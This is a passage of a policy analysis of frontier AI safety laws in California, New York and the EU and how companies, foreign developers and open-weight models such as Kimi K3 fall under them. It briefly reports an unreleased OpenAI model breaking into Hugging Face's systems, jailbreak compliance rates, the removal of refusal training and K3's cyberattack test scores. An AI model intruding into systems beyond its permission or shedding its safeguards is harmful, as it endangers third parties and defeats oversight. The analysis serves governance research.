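Anthropic may have removed the lower threshold because its models were getting close to it, or because the threshold had proved too vague to use. The timing fits both explanations, and public documents do not show which is right. Karnofsky has acknowledged that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

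Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and its new policy requires a broader Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund value these reports, particularly because they also cover some models used only inside the company. But Anthropic can still go ahead after reporting a high risk, so the new duty constrains it less than the old one did.

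The change to the biological threshold in May is harder to classify as a relaxation. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support cause far more damage than COVID-19. The May version requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist, but the weapon only has to be capable of consequences comparable to COVID-19's. A model that gave modest but real help with a far deadlier weapon might cross only the February threshold, while one that replaced a specialist in making a weapon no worse than COVID-19 might cross only the May threshold.

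OpenAI tightened its protections in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

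OpenAI then restricted what its models could reach from inside its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. If that increase applied to all of a company's work, a rival without such monitoring could do roughly a fifth more with the same budget.

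OpenAI therefore made a considerable sacrifice without waiting for its competitors to do the same. The breach and the test results may be enough to explain this decision. SB 53 could have reinforced it, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and a company that ignores its own framework can be fined. The public record doesn't show how much the possibility of a fine influenced OpenAI's executives.

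### Enforcement in Europe and California

The European Commission could not enforce its rules for these models until 2 August 2026, so it could not fine anyone over the February cases at the time. As of 5 December 2026, no information request, model evaluation, formal proceeding or fine under the new powers appears to have become public.

This is only weak evidence that the Commission has done nothing. The AI Office can hold its preferred technical discussions without announcing them, and four months is a short time to investigate a company. The Hugging Face breach and the uncertainty about Astra would be natural subjects for such a discussion, because OpenAI has signed the Code.

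California has had longer, but its maximum fine of $1 million per violation gives companies little reason to fear a case. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion, and at that rate the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A finding that a company had broken the law could hurt it more than the fine by reducing trust in it, which may explain why OpenAI disputed the allegation so firmly.

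State officials who read a company's confidential risk summaries may have questioned it about a weak safeguard without the public knowing. New York's law will not add a second enforcer until January 2027.

### Separating the law's effect from other causes

Researchers have compared companies' frameworks with each other and with the new laws. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, shows which common elements each company's policy contains and illustrates them with excerpts. It finds capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Eleven policies deal with protecting a model's parameters from theft.

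Such a count misses most of the changes described above. Anthropic's policy had capability thresholds before and after February 2026, so it would be one of the nine either way. METR also observes that most companies, unlike xAI and Magic, do not rely heavily on numerical tests, which makes it hard to tell whether a threshold has moved.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, assesses the quality of companies' practices. It credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and OpenAI with strong external testing. It also urges Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. SB 53 had been in effect for half a year by then, but it does not require thresholds as precise as the institute wants.

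The laws' origins make their effect harder to measure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state bills with the EU's AI Act and companies' own frameworks up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A company that already followed that practice would have had little to change on 1 January. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites. The laws might have a larger effect on companies that had never published one.

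There is also no good comparison group. California's law and the EU's rules cover most of the leading Western developers, so researchers cannot compare them with similar companies that no such law covers. Comparing the same companies before and after January 2026 is not much better. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in 2024 and xAI released its coding model in 2025, so companies loosened or disputed their commitments before the law took effect as well as after. There are too few cases to show a trend, models became much more capable over the same period, and watchdogs may have looked harder for violations once they had a law to cite.

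Anthropic openly dropped a central safety promise while SB 53 was in force, so the law evidently does not prevent this. Evidence from more companies over more years would be needed to show how often companies will do this, and whether they would have done it more often without the law. So far, the change most clearly attributable to the laws is that Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for regulators, since both companies cite the laws as their reason.

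## Smaller and foreign developers outside the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat California's law as binding on them, and both have signed the EU's Code of Practice. A common rule also has to cover their rivals. In the invented game between two developers, a third with weak safeguards took customers from both, and attackers could use its model when the other two turned them away. A real developer can be in that position because its models or revenue fall below a legal threshold, or because it is based in a country where the law is hard to enforce.

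### The legal limits

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute limit** | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| **Revenue limit for the heaviest duties** | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| **Models below the compute limit** | The Commission can add them to the class | Outside the law's main duties | Outside the law's main duties |
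| **Models from abroad** | Covered if the company offers them in the EU | The text does not say | Covered if the company develops, deploys or operates them in the state |

A company doesn't need $500 million in sales to train a model with 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the job takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Investors can supply that much to a company with no sales. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without releasing a product.

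If such a company trained a model above the limit, it would be a frontier developer in California but not a large one. Under the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it would have to publish a short report on each model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But it would not need a safety framework, and it would face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring all these duties, because the statute's fines apply only to large frontier developers. Its safety staff could still sue it for retaliating against them.

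California's revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue and includes affiliates (companies under the same control). A subsidiary of a large group therefore can't avoid the large-developer rules just because its own sales are low, but a fast-growing independent company can avoid them for a while. If it earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

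In the EU, even a company with no revenue has all the duties of Article 55 if its model is in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission can fine it up to 15 million euros.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

California's compute limit of 10^26 operations misses some models at the frontier as well as models behind it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

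Anthropic has since clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 also counts later training, so if Anthropic had left it out, the full total might have been over the limit. Most of this year's Claude models are therefore probably not frontier models under California law, unless the statute counts some computing that Anthropic did not.

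Anthropic is still a large frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the limit. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that its Mythos and Fable models are above the limit and that several of its Opus models are below. But most of SB 53's duties apply to particular models. A large developer's framework needs to cover only its frontier models, and the developer needs a transparency report only when it releases one of them. The statute encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models.

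For a Claude model below the limit, SB 53 therefore does not require Anthropic to set a capability threshold or keep to one. The ban on misleading statements might not apply either, because the statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. Lying to customers could still break other laws, and Anthropic publishes much of this information anyway. The whistleblower protection is wider and covers dangers from any foundation model, as long as the company has ever trained a frontier model.

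To decide whether OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a court would first have to decide whether it is a frontier model, because the duty to follow a framework concerns frontier models. OpenAI did not argue that the model was too small to qualify.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, so it probably still covers these Claude models. Some doubt remains because Anthropic said that many of them used "considerably less" than 10^26, but a model would have to use less than 10^25 to fall outside the presumption.

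A company that never trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a greater problem for a common rule. It would not count as a frontier developer, however capable its models were and however much it earned. If Anthropic can reach the frontier with less computing than that, a competitor presumably can too, at least once it learns similar methods.

The limit also becomes easier to avoid as methods improve. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. After about 25 months, it would fall below the EU's limit as well.

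In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick anticipated the opposite problem. It expected more models to cross the limit as computing became cheaper and companies invested more, so the law might reach further than legislators had intended. Both problems can occur together, since the largest developers may train ever larger models while others reach today's dangerous abilities with much smaller ones.

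Nesov's guesses suggest that the limit may still cover the very strongest models for now. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a rival would still need about 10^26 to match it, and more to match its successors. The limit is less useful for a threshold that weaker models have already crossed. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a model it released in May 2025, and a newcomer could probably match that model today with far less computing.

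When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. SB 53 also has a compute threshold, but legislators conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

### What counts towards the limit

SB 53 adds the operations used in a model's original training run to those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes to it. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 under a new name, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the second model crosses the limit and is a frontier model.

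The rule works less well when two companies share the work. Suppose A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and C trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The finished model is above the limit. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet that limit, and neither A nor C used enough. On the most natural reading, the finished model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish anything about it.

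The EU handles this case better. A's original model is well above 10^25, so A already has the duties in Article 55. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. C used about 22 per cent, so A alone would be responsible. If C had used 4 × 10^25, or 44 per cent, it would have had duties of its own.

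Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computing. The EU's guidelines count the computing a developer uses to generate such training data. SB 53 doesn't mention that computing, so a company could argue that only the small model's own training counts.

Even an honest count can be misleading, because SB 53 counts all arithmetic operations equally. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nesov writes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. A developer that switched to 8-bit numbers could cross the limit with the same chips in the same time, without making a model 4.4 times as good.

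### Changing a limit

The European Commission can change the EU's compute limit itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Before adding a smaller model to the systemic-risk class, it must consider factors including the model's test results, its training data and how widely people use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The Commission could therefore respond to a small but dangerous model without waiting for new legislation, although it would first have to notice and assess the model.

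California's procedure is slower. The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations on the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the department cannot change the definitions itself. Most California laws take effect in the January after they pass, so even if legislators adopted the first recommendations in 2027, the new limit would usually apply from 2028. At the rate of progress in Anthropic's example, developers would by then need only a third as much computing power for the same ability.

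The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the criteria for this review: a developer should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute limit does well on the first two but is harder for outsiders to verify, as Nesov's own estimates show. Before Kaplan's article, he had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations. If they are among the models below 10^26, his guess was at least three times too high.

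Legislators could instead use pretraining loss, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed as a basis for voluntary limits by companies. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower. A law based on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning and encourage developers to do more of it, whereas SB 53 at least counts that stage of training.

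Testing models for dangerous abilities would come closest to measuring what the law is meant to control, and Kaplan prefers to combine several such tests. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and California's criteria favour measures that can be determined before training begins. A law could use a low compute threshold to decide who must run the tests, then use the results to decide who has the heavier duties. The EU already does something fairly close to this.

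California may also rely less on size. The baseline standards that the Governor of California recommended in November 2026 would apply to all AI developers and include independent testing during training and before release. California's choice will matter elsewhere because SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

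### When a law reaches a foreign company

The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, even free of charge. A company outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative keeps the model's technical documents, answers the AI Office's questions, and must resign and inform the Office if the company breaks its duties. Companies that release a model under a free and open licence don't need a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

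SB 53 contains no territorial test. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, without saying where. A California court would still need some connection between the company and the state, and selling access to Californians would probably be enough. In 2023, the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A state can set conditions for what companies sell there, but California would have much more trouble regulating a developer with no customers there.

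A fine is only useful if the regulator can collect it. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce fines imposed by another country, so the regulator needs the company to have offices, bank accounts or customers in its jurisdiction. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, runs data centres in Germany and the United States, so it has much more to lose there than a developer that only offers a website and an app from China.

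Privacy regulators have already met this problem. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros before the Dutch regulator fined it another 30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch regulator said that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it was looking into holding the directors personally liable.

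Regulators can do more to limit distribution. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The AI Office could presumably put similar pressure on app stores, cloud companies and businesses that build on a foreign model. This would not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

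### DeepSeek and the legal tests

DeepSeek has published enough about its DeepSeek-V3 model to compare it with the limits. The company released V3 in December 2024 and built its well-known R1 model on it. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses at a time by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

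V3's training compute is a third of the EU's limit and a thirtieth of California's and New York's. Neither American law would require anything of DeepSeek. Unless the Commission designated V3 individually, the company would have only the EU's lighter duties for general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Because V3 came out before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply with those duties.

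V3 is two years old, and DeepSeek has probably used more computing for its later models. A successor trained with about three times as much computing as V3 would cross the EU's limit. DeepSeek would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, appoint a representative, and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. It has not signed the Code of Practice, so it would have to show that its own methods were adequate.

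A successor to DeepSeek's V3 would need 30 times as much computing to cross the American limits. That seems less likely now that Kaplan has disclosed that Anthropic, which can buy the best American chips, kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26. US export controls make those chips harder for DeepSeek to get, which gives it a strong reason to use less computing.

If DeepSeek did cross that limit, it might still avoid the heaviest duties because of its revenue. In early 2025, it published an estimate that it could earn about $562,000 a day from its models, or $205 million a year, if every user paid the full price of R1. It said its actual income was much lower. Its business has no doubt changed since then. California would also count the revenue of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, if the same person controls both. If their combined revenue was less than $500 million, DeepSeek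 would be one of the smaller frontier developers that California cannot fine under SB 53.

Alibaba's group revenue exceeds $100 billion a year, so only the compute limit could keep it out of the heaviest American duties. In September 2025, Alibaba said that it had trained Qwen3-Max, a model with over a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, the model would exceed the EU's limit if it used more than about 46 billion parameters at a time, and the American limits if it used more than about 460 billion. Models of this kind usually use a small fraction of their parameters at once, so Qwen3-Max may well be above the EU's limit but is probably below the American ones.

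### What Chinese rules require

Chinese developers are regulated at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow interim measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies. A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, in practice before its launch. The Chinese rule is stricter in this respect than the rules in California and New York, which let a company release a model without approval.

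However, the assessment mostly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights. A 2024 technical standard has companies test their models with thousands of questions, and the models must refuse at least 95 per cent of those on a list of forbidden subjects. A model could pass by refusing to discuss banned political topics and still help a novice with a dangerous pathogen. The measures also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

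Chinese institutions have recently paid more attention to catastrophic risks. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other companies signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance, including pledges to test their models for dangers and research frontier risks. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings, much like the capability thresholds of Western companies. A government-backed governance framework published in September 2025 discussed weapons and loss of human control. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call in general terms for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

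None of these documents requires DeepSeek to hold back a model that reaches a particular level of biological or cyber ability. The voluntary commitments are also easier to abandon than the American companies' frameworks, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow until they change them.

Tests suggest that safeguards differ between American and foreign models. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre is part of a government that wants American models to win customers, and developers in both countries have since released newer models. Still, the choice of questions alone can't explain such a large difference.

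### The argument that binding domestic developers helps foreign ones

The usual objection to a strict domestic law is that it would leave the public less safe. On this view, the law would slow the companies it covered while a foreign rival caught up and took their customers. The leading model would then have weaker safeguards than before, and domestic regulators would be unable to inspect its developer.

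Similar reasoning has shaped American policy. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to limit some AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. A state that regulates may therefore lose federal money as well as companies. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress intervened over SB 1047 in 2024.

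How much a domestic law helps a foreign rival depends partly on how far behind the rival is. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A two- or three-week delay for better testing would use up about a tenth of the average lead, while a six-month pause would use up nearly all of it. The objection is therefore much stronger against long pauses than against most of the safeguards companies now apply.

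The lead also limits the argument from marginal risk. If an American model crosses a biological threshold in March and a Chinese one follows in October, safeguards on the American model keep that capability from attackers for seven months. Governments could use the time to prepare, for example by improving the screening of DNA orders. After October, the safeguards would achieve less, but they would still protect people from attackers who couldn't get access to the Chinese model or didn't know how to use it.

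Disclosure costs are easier to estimate than the costs of safeguards. Suppose a company needs 20 people, at $500,000 each, to write the framework, reports and summaries that California and New York require. The $10 million total would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million limit and 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. That could matter to a company that has just crossed the limit, but it would be unlikely to determine which of the leading companies gets ahead.

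Safeguards raise a developer's costs. Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on ASL-3, and OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. A company that could not raise its budget to cover that 20 per cent would get a sixth less computing done. In Anthropic's example, larger budgets and better methods together multiply effective computing by nine in a year, so the company would make up the loss in about a month. That delay matters, but it is a seventh of the average Chinese lag. OpenAI accepted the extra computing costs even though no law set a minimum level of monitoring.

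These figures don't cover the protections that Anthropic thinks no company can take on alone, such as security strong enough to keep a foreign state from stealing a model. Those might delay a developer by far more than a month. But a stolen model would give the foreign rival the whole lead at once, so the competitiveness argument supports this safeguard more than any other.

A jurisdiction can reduce the loss further by applying the rule to every developer that sells there. In the game with a third developer, C cost A and B $20 million each. If half of that business were in places that did this, C would have to comply there or leave, and the loss would fall to roughly $10 million each. Large markets therefore have considerable influence over companies that want to sell in them. California and New York cannot use that influence on developers below their compute limits, because their laws impose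 no duties on those developers.

### Evidence from carbon prices

Climate policy can show how much activity moves when one country regulates and another does not. A carbon price makes steel and cement more expensive to produce at home, so factories abroad may produce more and emit more. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in foreign emissions divided by the fall in domestic ones.

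In 2014, the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies of carbon leakage, the rise in emissions elsewhere when some countries regulate theirs. When the models included no border measures, most estimates lay between 5 and 25 per cent of the regulated countries' cuts. The average was 14 per cent, so 86 per cent of the benefit remained.

Studies of actual climate policies have found mixed evidence of leakage. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence in 2019 that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2015 that when countries accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the carbon contained in their imports from countries without targets rose by about 8 per cent. This showed some leakage, but far too little to cancel the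 policy's effect.

The EU also softened the effect by giving exposed industries many of their emission permits free, and permit prices were low for much of the period. A tougher policy might have driven more production abroad. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) notes that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California and concludes that regulation and growth are compatible. This calls for similar caution, because most of those companies settled there before SB 53 existed, and the law's duties are too light to test that conclusion well.

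Carbon leakage is a reasonable guide to whether AI developers would relocate, because they depend on skilled staff, investors and data centres that are slow to move, much as steelmakers depend on furnaces. A developer that left California or the EU would also gain little if it still wanted to sell there.

Carbon leakage is a poor guide to what attackers would do. A steel buyer who changes supplier has to arrange contracts and shipping, and each tonne of foreign steel adds only a little to the harm. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another the same afternoon, and one success may be enough for a catastrophe. An 86 per cent reduction would be an excellent result for a climate policy, but with a threshold for biological risk, the remaining 14 per cent could include the only attacker capable of causing a catastrophe.

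## Open-weight models after release

An attacker refused by one chatbot can also download an open-weight model and run it with no company in between. The model's trained parameters (its weights) are public, so anyone can copy, run and modify it. Its developer can't see what people ask their copies, filter the answers, ban a user or take the copies back. Training the model to refuse requests still has some effect, but the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) finds that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

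Most of the duties described so far assume that the developer still controls its model. For an open-weight model, the law has to apply mainly before release, or else to the companies that later host or modify copies. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went through all these stages in the summer of 2026. Moonshot began selling access through its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model released up to then, according to GreenPT, a European company that hosts it.

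### Before release

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads a general-purpose model to a public repository for download in the EU has placed it on the market. The developer, not the repository, is the provider, so Moonshot has a provider's duties for K3.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence from keeping technical documentation for regulators, supplying it to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. The reasoning is that published weights and design details already make a model fairly transparent. Providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, and its provider can't avoid that classification by pointing to the safeguards it has added.

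K3 probably does not qualify, whatever its level of risk. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use and change the model, but a company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is disqualified if it requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

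The stricter duties apply only if K3 has systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Moonshot does not appear to have published a total for K3. The model uses 104 billion parameters at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Its predecessor, K2, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). If Moonshot used the same amount of data for K3, the rule of thumb applied earlier to DeepSeek-V3 gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. Slightly more data or a modest amount of reinforcement learning would take K3 over the limit, so the Act probably presumes that it has systemic risk. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's and New York's limit of 10^26 operations, which seems unlikely.

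California's SB 53 would treat a larger open-weight model like any other, because it has no open-source exemption and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. A large frontier developer would have to publish its transparency report by the day it released the weights. Its safety framework would also have to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but that requirement would stop applying to the model's weights once they were published. New York copied much of this text and probably treats open weights the same way.

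It is less clear whether the EU's duties apply early enough. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that it has no duties under the Act until release. The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with the main training run, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) also lists evaluation before release among the Commission's new powers.

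This disagreement matters less for a closed model, because the Commission can intervene later and the developer can still change the model or switch it off. The Commission could not have intervened before K3's release, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, six days after Moonshot published the weights.

### Safeguards that survive publication

Moonshot has not signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code is the best available guide to what the Commission might accept. The Code, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, requires a provider's safeguards to suit the way it releases the model and to withstand attempts to remove them, including by further training. The table shows what happens to the main kinds of safeguard once the weights are public.

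| Safeguard | Effect after the weights are public |
|---|---|
| **Removing dangerous material from the training data** | Remains in every copy, although someone with the right data may be able to teach the model what it missed |
| **Training the model to refuse** | Remains until someone trains it away |
| **Filtering and monitoring questions and answers** | Works only where the company running a copy chooses to do it |
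| **Vetting users** | Ends when anyone can download the model |
| **Protecting the weights from theft** | Has no further purpose, and the Code's duty ends |

The Code's safety margin for an open-weight model has to allow for people who disable the refusals, so the provider would have to justify the model's risk with the refusals removed. Under the same risk tier, a company could therefore judge the same model acceptable behind its own filters but unacceptable as a download.

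The Code suggests staged access as one safeguard, where the developer holds back the weights at first. Moonshot did something similar by selling access to K3 for 11 days before it released the weights. During that period, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

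In one test, K3 had to build a working attack from each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent overall, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month. But K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

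The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the leading American models got to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has a foothold.

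K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not report on biological weapons. Moonshot published the weights on the planned date. A regulator could not have made a developer wait for fuller results, because neither Europe nor the two American states has a rule requiring it.

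### Companies that host K3

Few businesses can run K3 themselves. Nebius' *Kimi K3* describes how engineers fitted it onto eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are among the most powerful on sale. Most customers will therefore rent access from a host. European hosts include GreenPT, Amsterdam-based Nebius and Berget AI, whose *Kimi K3 now available for evaluation* advertises the model on Swedish infrastructure under European law. In the United States, Microsoft's customers can use K3 through Fireworks AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 in return for up to 30 per cent of the revenue, according to a Reuters report relayed by China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*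 (2026).

None of these companies has to filter K3's answers under the laws examined here. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers and their representatives, and a host that offers an unchanged copy of a model already on the market is neither. The one exception is that a company that builds a model into a product in the EU becomes its provider if the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model there. Moonshot's licence contains no such exclusion. The duties in California and New York apply to those who train frontier models, so Microsoft may owe them for its own models but not for K3.

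A company that builds K3 into a chatbot for Europeans does have duties for the finished product. For example, rules on marking AI-generated content apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Commission adopted final guidelines on these transparency rules in July. The rules help people recognise AI output, but they don't limit what the model will help an attacker do.

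Contracts could fill part of this gap. The newsletter Interconnected observes that almost every cloud company that resells models needs Moonshot's agreement because it is above the $20 million limit in K3's licence. Moonshot could make filters a condition, but no law obliges it to, and the published licence contains little about safety beyond a requirement to obey applicable laws. Databricks, an American software company, has terms for its Kimi models that protect Moonshot's business by forbidding customers to build competing models or remove Moonshot's notices.

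### Companies that modify K3

*Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) reports that Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI for lawyers, trained its own model on top of K3. Under EU law, Harvey would be the provider of a new model only if it passed the one-third test for modified models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out this condition and describes such cases as exceptional.

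If K3 took 10^25 operations to train, Harvey would pass the test by using more than a third as many itself, or about 3.3 × 10^24. It would then have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties for its version. Few legal products need that much training, but some companies do pass the test. Lee Robinson of the coding company Cursor, quoted by Digital Applied, says only about a quarter of the computing in one of its models came from the base, Moonshot's K2.5. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing as went into the base, or nine times what the test requires.

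The test works reasonably well for companies that make a model much more capable, but it misses people who use little compute to make one more dangerous. Training away K3's refusals with 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, for example, would take about 6 × 10^18 operations by the same rule of thumb, and the Commission's limit is about half a million times higher. The guidelines base the test on whether the modification significantly changes the model's abilities or systemic risk, and call the one-third figure indicative. The Commission could therefore argue that a company selling an unfiltered K3 had become a provider, but that argument would go against the plain wording of its own FAQ.

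The original developer is mostly responsible for cheap modifications and has to anticipate them before release. A criminal who modifies a private copy has no duties under these rules because they are not placing a model on the market, although using the model for an attack is a crime.

| Who | EU duties for the model | California and New York duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
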